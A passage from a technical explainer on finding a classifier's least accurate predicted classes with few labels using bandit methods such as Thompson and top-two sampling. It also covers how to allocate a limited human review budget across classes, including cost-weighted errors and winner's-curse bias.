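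Suppose the last class on the list has an error rate of 0.5 and the next class has an error rate of 0.4. Then d(0.4, 0.5) is 0.020, so the next class should get about 50 × log T labels, or about 340 after 1,000 rounds and 460 after 10,000. Every class on the list gets a label in almost every round. The extra 9,000 rounds add only about 120 labels to the next class, though comparing the two classes depends equally on both error rates.

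After n labels from the 60% class, the probability that it is really as bad as the 50% class shrinks roughly like e^(−n × d). If n is log T / d, this equals 1/T, so doubling the number of rounds, T, only halves the probability of a wrong list. If the method had kept giving the 60% class a fixed share of the labels, doubling the rounds would also double n and square the probability. Starting from a 1% chance of error, doubling the rounds reduces it to 0.5% in the first case and would reduce it to 0.01% in the second.

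### Top-two Thompson sampling

Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proved that Thompson sampling has this weakness and proposed a small change to remove it. Thompson sampling picks each class with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the worst. Once that probability reaches 95% for "lizard", about 19 of every 20 labels go to "lizard", and only one goes to the other classes that might be worse. Ji illustrates the same tendency with a simulation of two arms that succeed 80% and 20% of the time. In one run, Thompson sampling pulled the first arm 6 times and the second 4 times in the first ten pulls. After 100 pulls, the totals were 95 and 5.

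That is what a gambler wants. Someone who wants to be sure which arm is better would pull the second arm more often. Russo's top-two version therefore works like this:

1. Draw a value for every class, as before, and call the class with the lowest draw the first choice.
2. With probability β, label a case from the first choice.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing new values for all the classes until a different class has the lowest draw, and label a case from that one.

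If β is ½, the worst class gets half of the labels in the long run. The rest go to its rivals, mostly the closest ones, because those win the repeated draws most often. Russo showed that the probability of a wrong answer then falls exponentially with the number of labels. With the best β for the problem, no other method achieves a faster rate. With β = ½, the rate is at least half of the best possible for every problem, so users can leave β at ½ without much risk.

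Russo also ran a simulation with five arms whose success rates were 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If these are treated as error rates, the arms represent five predicted classes with accuracies from 90% down to 50%. To become 95% sure which arm had the highest rate, Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements than the top-two version, and to become 99% sure it needed over 250% more. The top-two methods also needed fewer than half as many measurements as an even split across the arms. At low levels of confidence, though, ordinary Thompson sampling was just as fast as the top-two version.

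In *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022) note that earlier guarantees on the number of samples needed for a chosen confidence covered only bell-shaped outcomes with known variances. They extend these guarantees to any outcomes within fixed limits, which include labels that are either right or wrong. They call the two candidates the "leader" and the "challenger", and show that a program can take the class with the lowest observed accuracy as the leader and choose only the challenger at random.

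The advantage may not appear on real classifiers. Ji and colleagues compared the two versions on all five of their datasets and found that they ranked the worst class correctly almost equally quickly, so they used the ordinary version for their main results. This fits with Russo's simulation, since ranking the worst class first takes much less evidence than being 99% sure of it. The test sets may also have helped the ordinary version. CIFAR-100 has only about 100 photographs per predicted class, so Thompson sampling would run out of "lizard" predictions to label long before it wasted thousands of labels on them.

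Russo's method has a natural extension from finding a single best arm to finding the m worst classes, though Russo's proofs cover only the single-arm case. The extended method draws values for all classes twice, notes the m classes with the lowest values each time, and repeats the second draw until the two sets differ. It then labels predictions from the classes that appear in only one of the sets. In the four-class example, the first draw gave "lizard" and "shark". If the second gave "lizard" and "seal", the method would label one "shark" prediction and one "seal" prediction, but no "lizard" predictions. This puts the labels where they should go, at the boundary between the m worst classes and the rest.

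### How many labels a small gap costs

*Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (Harding and Kandasamy, 2025) summarises two forms of the identification problem. With a fixed budget, the user can buy T labels and wants the smallest chance of a wrong answer, as when a hospital has paid for 500 expert diagnoses. With fixed confidence, the user chooses an acceptable chance of a wrong answer, δ, and wants to reach it with as few labels as possible. For example, a regulator that demands 95% certainty sets δ to 0.05.

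In both forms, the gap between the classes determines the cost. To separate two classes whose accuracies differ by Δ, the number of labels has to grow in proportion to

(1/Δ²) × log(1/δ).

The next table shows approximately how many labels per class we need before an observed accuracy gap of a given size makes us 95% or 99% sure which of two classes is worse. The numbers are for classes with accuracies around 55%.

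| Gap in accuracy | Labels per class, 95% sure | Labels per class, 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 33 | 67 |
| 10 points | 130 | 270 |
| 5 points | 540 | 1,070 |
| 2 points | 3,300 | 6,700 |
| 1 point | 13,400 | 26,800 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% doubles the number of labels needed to tell which of two classes has the higher error rate, but halving the gap between their error rates quadruples it. When the gap is one percentage point, this takes more labels than the whole CIFAR-100 test set contains.

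Theorists measure the difficulty of the whole problem by adding up 1/Δ² over all the classes, and call the sum H. If Δ is the gap between a class and the nearest class on the other side of the boundary, H is about 31,600 in the earlier example with 40 classes. The two classes at 59% and 60% contribute 20,000 of this. Removing all the classes above 70% would make it only slightly easier to separate the list from the remaining classes.

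Successive Rejects, which Mukherjee and Moharir use as a starting point, is a simple method for a fixed budget. In each round, the user labels the same number of predictions from every remaining class, then drops the class that looks most accurate. With four classes and 100 labels, the user drops the first class when each has about 16 labels and the second when each remaining class has about 21. The last two end up with about 32 each, compared with 25 under an even split. The method's chance of error falls exponentially as the budget grows relative to a difficulty measure much like H. To find m classes, the user would also need to set aside classes that clearly belong on the list, since they need no more labels. Mukherjee and Moharir, like Harding and Kandasamy, analyse the search for one best arm, so their guarantees don't carry over unchanged to a list.

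The formulas explain what makes a problem hard, but they are a poor guide to how many labels to buy. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, used a bandit method to find the best of many language models or prompts without running all of them on every test question. They proved that with K candidates and T evaluations, their method finds the best one with a probability of at least

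1 − 2TK × e^(−(T − K)/(18H)).

Zhou and colleagues' easiest benchmark has 154 language models, 805 questions and an H of 966. For a 95% guarantee, the formula requires about 375,000 evaluations, three times as many as it takes to run every model on every question, so a user who waited for the guarantee would never stop early. Yet in their experiments, they could identify the best candidate with 5% to 15% of the usual resources.

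### When to stop labelling

An obvious rule is to stop labelling when the posterior probability that the provisional list is exactly right reaches a threshold such as 95%. In the four-class example, "shark" has a 23% chance of being worse than "seal" after the round in the table, so that probability is at most 77% and labelling would continue.

On a real dataset, the user might never be able to stop under this rule. Even with all 10,000 CIFAR-100 labels, "lizard" had only a 68% probability of being the worst class, and the ten-class list is far less certain.

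Listing the wrong one of two classes with nearly the same accuracy adds very few errors to the final decisions. Suppose 100 classes are equally common and people are equally accurate on all of them. If the list includes a class with 59% accuracy instead of one with 58%, the final decisions contain one extra error in every 10,000 cases. Few organisations would buy 13,400 labels for each of the two classes to avoid that error.

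Harding and Kandasamy build this trade-off into the problem. Their user has neither a fixed budget nor a fixed confidence, and instead minimises

(probability of a wrong choice) + c × (expected number of labels),

where c is the cost of one label as a fraction of the cost of a wrong choice. A second version replaces the probability with the expected loss in quality, which suits routing better because it treats near-ties as harmless.

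Their analysis of two arms applies when two classes are candidates for the last place on a list. Let c be the cost of one label divided by the cost of a wrong choice. If the classes' error rates differ by less than about √(c/4), no method can do much better than guessing, because the labels would cost more than the mistake. For example, if a wrong choice costs as much as 1,000 labels, c is 0.001 and this threshold is 1.6 percentage points. Since the user doesn't know the actual gap, their method labels predictions from the two classes in turn and stops as soon as the difference is statistically clear. If it is still unclear after 1/(2ec) labels per class (184 in this example, where e ≈ 2.718), the method stops and picks the class with the higher observed error rate.

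A usable rule for a list of m classes can combine a tolerance with a cap in the same way:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as two percentage points, and the largest number of labels you are willing to buy.
2. After every 100 labels or so, take the m classes with the lowest posterior means as the provisional list.
3. Draw an accuracy for every class from its posterior, 10,000 times. In each round, calculate how much higher the average drawn accuracy of the provisional list is than the average of the m lowest draws.
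4. Stop when this difference is below the tolerance in 95% of the rounds, or when the labels run out.

If ten classes together make up 10% of the predictions and people are equally accurate on every class, a tolerance of two points allows at most about two extra errors per 1,000 cases. The rule rarely stops too soon, because the posteriors are wide at the start and produce some very low draws by chance, which make the provisional list look poor in comparison. But the 95% is a posterior probability that depends on a sensible prior, and it doesn't guarantee that a user who checks the rule dozens of times will be wrong in at most one project in 20.

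The labels collected during the search are not a fair sample for estimating accuracy. If the first few "shark" predictions an expert checks happen to be right, the method stops labelling "shark" and the estimate stays too high, whereas if they happen to be wrong, the method labels more and the estimate recovers. Observed accuracies therefore tend to be too high, especially for classes that the method dropped early. An organisation should check a small random sample of predictions from the classes that are not on the list before it lets the model handle them without review.

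## How many labels does choosing them actively save?

In simulations on ImageNet, Ji and colleagues found that Thompson sampling identifies the least accurate of 1,000 predicted classes with about a tenth of the labels that random labelling needs. On another dataset, also in simulation, it needed more labels than random labelling. The saving depends on how far apart the classes' accuracies are and on how strictly one defines success.

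### The simulations

The simulations used the test sets of all five datasets that Ji measured: CIFAR-100 (10,000 cases), ImageNet (50,000), SVHN (about 26,000), 20 Newsgroups (about 7,500) and DBpedia (70,000). ResNet-family networks classified the photographs, and the language model BERT classified the texts in 20 Newsgroups and DBpedia.

Each simulated search starts with every label hidden and reveals one label at a time. Ji and colleagues ran each search 1,000 times because the cases that come up first vary by chance. They compared random labelling with a flat prior, random labelling with a prior based on the model's scores, and Thompson sampling with the same score-based prior.

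A method passed their test once its mean reciprocal rank exceeded 0.99. To compute this measure for one run, sort the classes from the lowest estimated accuracy to the highest. Each of the m truly worst classes then gets a rank, which is one plus the number of classes ahead of it that don't belong among the m worst. The score for the run is

(1/m) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_m),

and the mean reciprocal rank is the average score over the 1,000 runs.

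Suppose the three worst classes are "lizard", "seal" and "otter", and a run ranks "lizard" first, followed by "otter", "shrew" and "seal". "Lizard" and "otter" both have rank 1 because no class outside the worst three is ahead of them. "Seal" has rank 2 because "shrew" is ahead of it. The run's score is the mean of the reciprocal ranks, (1 + 1 + ½)/3 = 0.83. The order of the three worst classes relative to each other doesn't affect the score.

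The 0.99 threshold is much stricter for one class than for ten. With one class, a run that ranks the worst class second scores 0.5, so the average stays above 0.99 only if fewer than 2% of runs fail to rank it first. With ten classes, a run with one wrong class on the list can still score 0.95, so nearly 20% of runs can produce an imperfect list.

The table gives the share of the test set that each method had to label, with the number of labels in brackets. The ranges for random labelling cover both priors.

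| Dataset | Target | Random labelling | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Worst class | 81–83% (8,100–8,300) | 24.9% (2,490) |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst ten | 99.8% (9,980) | 55.1% (5,510) |
| ImageNet | Worst class | 95–97% (47,500–48,500) | 9.3% (4,650) |
| ImageNet | Worst ten | 98–100% (49,000–50,000) | 17.1% (8,550) |
| DBpedia | Worst class | about 8% (5,600) | 11.6% (8,120) |

Nearly all of the saving on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet comes from choosing which class to label, since changing the prior changes the random-labelling results by only a point or two. ImageNet gains more because it has more classes that a search can rule out early. It has about 50 photographs per predicted class, so 4,650 labels would cover every photograph in only 93 of the 1,000 classes.

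None of the other bandit methods that Ji and colleagues tried was clearly faster than ordinary Thompson sampling.

### Why it barely helped on SVHN and lost on DBpedia

On SVHN, active selection saved few labels because the ten digits are so close in accuracy that it could rule out hardly any of them. If two digits have accuracies of 94% and 95%, a user needs about 2,800 labels for each to be 95% sure which is worse, but the test set has only about 2,600 photographs per digit.

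Random labelling easily finds the worst class on DBpedia. The model is 99% accurate overall, and its worst class, at about 96%, is far enough below most of the others to show up after roughly 400 labels per class. Choosing labels actively can therefore save few labels, but that doesn't explain why Thompson sampling needed about 2,500 more than random labelling.

The score prior is a likely cause. If the scores in a class average 0.99, the prior is Beta(1.98, 0.02), which makes errors look almost impossible until one is found. A class with 96% accuracy has a 44% chance of starting with 20 correct predictions in a row. Its posterior is then Beta(21.98, 0.02), and only about one draw in 200 falls below 96%, compared with 42% of draws under a flat prior. If this is the worst class, Thompson sampling would almost stop labelling it and would instead label better classes that happened to show an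 early error. Top-two sampling draws from the same posteriors, so it would have the same problem.

If this explanation is right, the remedy is to label 100 predictions from each of the 14 classes before the search starts. This would take only 1,400 labels, and a class with 96% accuracy would then have less than a 2% chance of showing no errors.

### Searching for the costliest classes

Some mistakes are worse than others, so Ji and colleagues also searched CIFAR-100 for the predicted classes with the highest expected cost. If c_jk is the cost of predicting class k when the true class is j, the expected cost of a prediction of class k is

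Σ_j c_jk × P(y = j | ŷ = k).

They tried two ways of weighting mistakes. In the first, misclassifying a photograph of a person counted ten times as much as any other mistake. In the second, confusing classes from different groups, such as a vehicle and a fish, counted ten times as much as confusing two classes from the same group.

The class with the highest expected cost may not be the least accurate one. For example, if "lizard" predictions are wrong 57% of the time but the true class is always another reptile, their expected cost under the second set of costs is 0.57. A class that is wrong only 20% of the time, with half of its errors outside its own group, has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.1.

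Active selection again needed fewer labels than random labelling. But the search is harder, because the user has to learn how often each true class turns up among the predictions of class k, not only how often the model is right. This requires replacing the Beta distribution with its many-class version, the Dirichlet distribution, which has 100 probabilities for each predicted class. A few rare but serious errors can also determine the ranking, and a small sample may contain none of them.

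### The finite test set makes the search look easier

All these simulations treat the ranking on the full test set as the truth, so a method that labels everything gets a perfect score by definition. But that ranking is uncertain. The 2,490 labels in the table give at least 98% agreement with the full test set's answer, "lizard", which has about a one in three chance of being wrong.

A finite test set reduces the number of labels needed to tell which class is worse. Suppose "lizard" predictions are right 43% of the time and those of the next-worst class 50%. Once a user has labelled 82 of the 100 predictions in each class, only the 18 unknown labels in each can change the order, and the chance of ranking the two classes wrongly is about 2%. If new predictions kept arriving, as they do in a working system, the user would need about 420 labels per class to be equally sure which is worse in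 the long run.

The 99.8% figure for the worst ten classes also depends partly on the test set. It suggests that the tenth and eleventh classes are almost tied, so a few photographs determine which one makes the list. Random labelling has to cover nearly the whole test set to settle that, and the answer could easily change with another 10,000 photographs.

The models are also old. A newer model that makes fewer errors in every class would probably have smaller accuracy gaps between classes, making its test set more like SVHN or DBpedia than CIFAR-100. The tenfold saving on ImageNet is better read as what active selection can achieve with many classes whose accuracies vary widely.

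### Accuracy lost through a wrong choice

Mean reciprocal rank is a poor measure for routing because it ignores the difference in accuracy between a missed class and the class listed in its place. Suppose a run on CIFAR-100 lists nine of the ten worst classes correctly, but includes a class with 59% accuracy instead of "baby", at 58%, which it ranks eleventh. The run scores 0.95. Another run that lists "keyboard", at 96%, and ranks "lizard", at 43%, eleventh gets the same score. If people are equally accurate on every class, the first mistake adds one error per 10,000 cases and the second adds 53.

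A better measure is the overall accuracy lost by reviewing the chosen list, S, instead of the best one, S*. If people are equally accurate on every class and both lists cover the same share of the predictions, this is

Σ_{k in S} p_k θ_k − Σ_{k in S*} p_k θ_k,

where p_k is again class k's share of the predictions.

*Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) uses this kind of measure for a problem with the same structure. A policymaker can treat only K of M groups, such as schools, and wants the largest total benefit. In routing, the groups are predicted classes, the treatment is human review, and the benefit is the human advantage.

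Choosing a good set of groups takes far fewer samples than accurately estimating every group's benefit. For M groups, estimating each benefit to within ε takes on the order of M/ε² samples. Choosing groups whose total benefit is within a fraction ε of the best possible takes on the order of M/ε, if the benefits are spread out fairly smoothly. With 100 groups and ε = 0.05, that is 40,000 samples versus 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

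If every group's benefit is estimated with an error of at most ρ, any group more than 2ρ above or below the cut-off for treatment ends up on the correct side. Only groups closer to the cut-off can be swapped across it by mistake, and each swap reduces the benefit by at most about 4ρ. If the benefits are spread out smoothly, the share of groups that close to the cut-off is also proportional to ρ. The total loss is therefore proportional to ρ², so an accuracy of about √ε is enough.

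The argument fails if many groups are far enough from the cut-off for mistakes to matter but too close for coarse estimates to show which side they are on. Casacuberta and Hardt checked data from five randomised trials in education, economic development, employment and health care. In all five, they could choose nearly the best groups with even fewer samples than their theory predicts.

Their method splits the samples evenly across the groups instead of choosing them actively. If an even split already gives a good list, active selection adds less than the CIFAR-100 table suggests. The ten worst classes in CIFAR-100 have an average accuracy of about 53%, against 74% overall, so sending them to people gives an overall accuracy about 2.1 points higher than sending ten random classes.

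If class accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, a user who splits the labels evenly and picks the ten classes with the lowest observed accuracy gets about two-thirds of those 2.1 points with ten labels per class, 80% with 25, and 90% with 55. The shortfalls from the full gain are about 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 points.

With 55 labels per class, or 5,500 in total, active selection passes Ji and colleagues' test for finding the ten worst classes, while random labelling needs almost the entire test set. But by this estimate, even a perfect list would prevent only about two more errors per 1,000 cases than the list from splitting the labels evenly. With 1,000 labels, active selection could prevent up to seven more errors per 1,000 cases. Rerunning the 1,000 simulations and scoring them by accuracy lost would show how much of that reduction it achieves.

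### Newer ways to save labels

Most of the label-saving methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate a model's overall performance. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) reused the Irvine group's method this way on the same five datasets. On CIFAR-100, the method's typical error in estimating overall accuracy was 7.5 points with 60 labels and 7.4 with 80, compared with 5.5 and 5.0 for random labelling. On the other four datasets, it was more accurate than random labelling with both 60 and 80 labels.

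The score prior explains the poor result on CIFAR-100. The prior has the same weight as two labels in each of 100 classes, or 200 in total, and the scores there are ten points too high. With 60 real labels, the estimate should therefore be about 10 × 200/260 = 7.7 points too high, which is close to the error that Zhu, Wu and Xu measured. They also found that two common ways of judging such estimators, the root-mean-square error and a significance test for bias, favoured different methods in 22 of 30 comparisons. They propose setting a tolerance and checking whether an estimator stays within it. A list of classes could be judged similarly, with a tolerance for lost accuracy.

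*Active testing* is the usual name for choosing test cases to estimate a model's overall performance with fewer labels. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a second, often smaller, language model to identify cases where the tested model is likely to do badly. They label more of those cases and reweight the results to remove the bias this introduces. The estimate typically has 25% to 50% less error than one from labelling cases at random.

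That approach doesn't directly apply to models that write free text. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead group the questions by how much a smaller model's answers vary in meaning. They label more questions from large groups and from groups where the answers vary most, which saves 22.9% of the labels on average. Like Berrada and colleagues, they produce one figure for the whole model, so a manager can't use it to decide which predictions to review.

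Poor guesses about where a model fails can make active testing worse than random labelling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) reports this on CIFAR-100 for the reweighting method that Berrada and colleagues use. The paper's own method corrects the estimate with cheap labels from another strong model, and it beat random labelling on CIFAR-100. Its main estimate is also an overall average, but it comes with a confidence interval. In simulations with up to 500 labels, its 90% intervals were narrower than those of the other methods and needed no more labels to reach the intended coverage.

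Other methods produce a separate estimate for each group. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) divides human labels among many tasks, giving more to tasks where the AI's predictions leave the most variation unexplained. Compared with an even split, this reaches the same error with up to 22.7% fewer labels in synthetic data, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions. A user could sort the estimates to find the worst task, but the method doesn't concentrate labels on tasks near the cutoff of a list. The small saving in the survey fits the CIFAR-100 results, where active selection barely improved the estimates across all classes.

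*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) gives a method for choosing which examples to label when comparing groups the user has named in advance, but the method doesn't search for the worst group. One test used chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40. The method's estimates were about as precise as those from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels.

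Searches of that kind exist for other targets. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) treats whole models as the arms of a bandit. Different models' results on the same question tend to be correlated, whereas a label for a "lizard" prediction gives no direct information about "seal" predictions. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for prompts on which a language model fails only occasionally. It ranks the prompts that have produced no failures so far and runs the remaining tests on those that seem most likely to produce one.

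Wrong predictions may also share a feature that no predicted class captures. For example, a toxicity filter may tend to misjudge comments about one religion. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, 2025) ask a person whether selected examples belong to such a group, then train a small classifier to find the rest. They get good results with 2% to 10% of the available answers about group membership. However, they assume that the correct label of every example is already known, and a user searching for the worst classes wants to collect as few of those labels as possible.

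The methods for overall averages could still help with that search. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues say their method also works within each group of a test set that someone has already divided, so a user could apply it to the "lizard" predictions alone. But its intervals rely on large samples, and most classes get only a few labels before a search drops them.

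## With a fixed review budget, which classes should go to people?

Suppose an organisation has measured the accuracy of every predicted class, and its reviewers can decide a share b of the cases. It should send reviewers the classes where their decisions improve most on the model's.

### What each class adds

If the model decides everything, overall accuracy is Σ p_k θ_k, where p_k is again class k's share of the predictions. If people decide every case in a set of classes, S, their accuracy h_k replaces θ_k inside S, so

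accuracy = Σ_k p_k θ_k + Σ_{k in S} p_k (h_k − θ_k), subject to Σ_{k in S} p_k ≤ b.

The first sum is the same for every list, so only the second matters. Each class on the list adds its size times its human advantage to the second sum and uses p_k of the budget.

Choosing S is a knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited capacity. Here the weight of a class is p_k and its value is p_k(h_k − θ_k), so its value per unit of weight is h_k − θ_k. If people may take part of a class, the best solution, which George Dantzig published in 1957, is to sort the classes from highest to lowest h_k − θ_k, take them in that order, and take only as much of the last one as fits.

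Suppose a plan reviews cases with a 30-point human advantage but leaves out others with a 40-point advantage. Swapping 1% of all cases from the first group for 1% from the second takes no extra review time and raises accuracy by 0.1 points. The sorted plan is the only one that such a swap can't improve.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez proved the same result for individual cases in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021). For any fixed model and any cap on review, the best policy sends people the cases where the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than some threshold. The threshold is never below zero, so if people are no better than the model on the remaining cases, the rest of the budget should go unused. A router that uses only the predicted class has one such difference in expected loss for each class, h_k − θ_k.

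Splitting a class is easy because people can review a random sample of its cases. Reviewing only whole classes can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose the budget is 10% of predictions, class A makes up 6% of predictions with a 40-point advantage, and classes B and C make up 5% each with a 35-point advantage. Taking A first leaves too little room for all of B or C and gains 2.4 points. Taking B and C instead gains 3.5 points, and taking A with four-fifths of B gains 3.8. With 100 small classes, splitting hardly matters because the unused part of the budget is smaller than one class.

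Ji's rule, lowest accuracy first, is the special case in which h_k is the same for every class. It also gives the right order when people are less accurate on the model's hard classes, as long as their accuracy falls by less than the model's does from one class to the next.

### Ten classes out of 100

Here is an example with made-up figures. A model has 100 equally common predicted classes and is right 74% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on its ten worst classes. People are right 90% of the time on every class and can take 10% of the cases. The gain is

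0.10 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.04,

so accuracy rises from 74% to 78%.

Out of 10,000 cases, people decide 1,000. The model would have got 500 of those wrong and people get 100 wrong, so total errors fall from 2,600 to 2,200 and overall accuracy rises by four points. Reviewing ten classes chosen at random would have gained 1.6 points, so choosing the worst classes adds the other 2.4. The remaining 2,100 errors are in the 90 classes that nobody reviews, so even perfect reviewers could only raise overall accuracy to 79%. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, where the ten worst classes average about 53% accuracy, reviewers with 90% accuracy would raise overall accuracy by 3.7 points.

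The model's accuracy on the last class on the list shows how many errors a larger budget would prevent. If that accuracy is 58%, 100 more reviews of similar cases prevent about 32 errors, or one for every three reviews. If it is 74%, they prevent only 16. A manager who knows the cost of an error can use these figures to set the budget, and stop adding classes when preventing an error costs more than the error itself.

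Real review capacity is rarely a fixed share, because cases wait in a queue and the queue is longer on some days. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for this situation when people are always right. It sends a case to people if the model's accuracy on that group of cases is below

1 − M/c,

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of one more review, including the delay it causes for later cases. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10. If a review costs 2 when the queue is empty, people should get every group below 80% accuracy. If a backlog raises M to 5, they should get only the groups below 50%. The groups in their experiments are levels of agreement among a language model's repeated answers, but predicted classes would fit the same formula. On medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference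 when experts finished each case before the next arrived. It mattered a great deal when they were slower.

### When the least accurate class is the wrong one to send

The next table lists four of ResNet-110's ten worst classes, with invented figures for human reviewers. Each class makes up 1% of predictions, and the reviewers have time for two of the four classes.

| Predicted class | Model (θ_k) | People (h_k) | Human advantage |
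|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 43% | 48% | 5 points |
| Otter | 51% | 75% | 24 points |
| Couch | 56% | 95% | 39 points |
| Baby | 58% | 93% | 35 points |

Sending the classes with the lowest accuracy, "lizard" and "otter", to reviewers prevents 29 errors per 10,000 cases, while sending "couch" and "baby" prevents 74. "Lizard" has the most errors, but reviewers can't correct many of them if the photographs are too small and blurred to tell a lizard from a snake.

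To rank classes by human advantage, the organisation has to measure h_k as well as θ_k. This takes two human judgements per case: a reviewer's answer, given under normal working conditions, and a trustworthy label to compare it with. The answers should come from individual reviewers unless a panel will do the reviewing. Okati and colleagues show that, for squared error, replacing reviewers' varying answers with one typical answer biases the estimate of the reviewers' loss.

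If measuring reviewers' accuracy on all 100 classes costs too much, a reasonable compromise is to measure it on the 20 or 30 classes where the model does worst. On a class where the model is 90% accurate, even perfect reviewers can beat it by only ten percentage points.

### Ten classes may not be a tenth of the cases

In Ji's example, ten classes make up exactly 10% of the cases. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs in each true class, but the budget depends on how often the model *predicts* each class. ResNet-110's predictions are spread fairly evenly. Ji counts 481 in the group "human" and 511 in "trees", where perfect balance would give 500 each.

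Other models spread their predictions much less evenly across classes. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran CLIP, a model that classifies photographs by matching them to short text descriptions, on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet. CLIP predicted one class more than 3,500 times, about three times as often as that class occurred. They attribute much of the imbalance to similarity between classes. The classes CLIP predicts least often tend to have close lookalikes, and CLIP assigns their photographs to other classes.

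A class that a model predicts too often is bound to have low accuracy. Recall is at most 1, so Bayes' rule puts a ceiling on θ_k:

θ_k ≤ P(y = k) / P(ŷ = k).

The class CLIP predicts most often therefore can't be right much more than a third of the time, even if the model recognises every true example. Wang and colleagues found that many of the most frequently predicted classes do have low precision, so a list of the worst classes will tend to include larger-than-average ones and exceed the review budget. If the ten worst of 100 classes are each 1.4 times the average size, they make up 14% of the cases, and a 10% budget covers only about seven of them.

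The list can also leave part of the review budget unused. Suppose that, in every 10,000 cases, a class occurs 100 times but the model predicts it only 60 times, and 30 of those predictions are right. The predictions are 50% accurate, but reviewing all of them for ten such classes would cover only 6% of cases.

The remedy requires no labels. The organisation counts how often the model predicts each class in its own unlabelled cases, then selects classes from the top of the ranking until their shares of the predictions add up to b. It should count again whenever the supplier changes the model. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) examines an adjustment to CLIP that brings its internal representations of images and text closer together on average. The adjustment raised the scores of some classes more than others, and the size of the increase predicted which classes CLIP then chose too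 often.

The classes with the lowest accuracy should go to reviewers first, even if other classes have more errors in total. Class size determines how much of the review budget each class uses. If class A makes up 5% of predictions at 70% accuracy and class B makes up 1% at 45%, A has 150 errors per 10,000 cases and B has 55. But with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, 100 reviews prevent 20 errors in A and 45 in B.

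### Mistakes with different costs

So far every error has counted the same. Ji's counterexample is a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for a crosswalk, which is far worse than most other mistakes. Classes can then be ranked by expected cost per prediction, as in Ji and colleagues' search for the costliest classes:

C_k = Σ_j c_jk θ_jk,

where c_jk is again the cost of mistaking class j for class k, and θ_jk is short for P(y = j | ŷ = k). Correct predictions cost nothing. If every error costs 1, C_k is simply 1 − θ_k, and ranking by cost is the same as ranking by accuracy.

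Suppose people check a program's labels for street photographs that will later train a car. "Hedge" predictions are right 70% of the time, and the rest show bushes, a mistake with a cost of 1. "Crosswalk" predictions are right 95% of the time. Another 3% show other road markings, also at a cost of 1, and 2% show pedestrians, at a cost of 100. The expected costs are

hedge: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

crosswalk: 0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.03.

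Ranking classes by accuracy sends "hedge" predictions to people first, but weighting mistakes by their seriousness puts "crosswalk" first, because its average weighted error per prediction is almost seven times as high. "Crosswalk" moves ahead only when missing a pedestrian counts more than 13.5 times as much as an ordinary mistake, so "hedge" would still come first at the ten-to-one ratio that Ji and colleagues used in their experiments.

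Reviewers make mistakes too, so classes should be ranked by the model's expected cost minus the reviewers' expected cost on the same cases. If reviewers overlook a quarter of those pedestrians but make no other errors on "crosswalk" predictions, their expected cost is 0.50, and review reduces the expected cost by 1.53 per case, still far more than it could for "hedge".

The organisation has to judge how harmful each kind of error is, and the rare errors that determine the order of the classes are hard to measure. A sample of 100 "crosswalk" predictions contains no pedestrians about 13% of the time, which would make "crosswalk" look like one of the safest classes.

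### Why the chosen classes look worse than they are

All these formulas use true accuracies, but an organisation has only estimates. Suppose 100 classes all have a true accuracy of 75%, and an expert labels 20 predictions from each. By chance, some classes will have 11 correct predictions and others 18. The ten lowest estimates will average about 58%.

If people are also right 75% of the time, the formula forecasts a gain of 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.58), or 1.7 points, but the real gain is zero. If people are right 90% of the time, it forecasts 3.2 points, but the real gain is 1.5, the same as for any other ten classes. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. An option at the top (or here, the bottom) of a noisy ranking is usually there partly by luck.

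Ranking by estimated human advantage makes the problem worse, because it also favours classes where the reviewers happened to do well. If the true advantage is 15 points in every class, true human accuracy is 90%, and each class has 20 independent reviewer answers, the ten largest estimated advantages average about 35 points. Using one human accuracy figure for all classes may give a better list, unless there is good evidence that people's accuracy differs between classes.

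Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give a simple way to check whether classes differ at all. On average,

observed variance between groups = true variance + average sampling variance.

An accuracy estimate from n labels has a sampling variance of θ(1 − θ)/n, where θ is the true accuracy. With 20 labels per class and 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 9.7 points. If the observed accuracies also have a standard deviation of 9.7 points across classes, chance explains all of the variation. If their standard deviation is 13 points, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, since 13² − 9.7² ≈ 8.7². When Lum and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to a model that predicts income, differences between demographic groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

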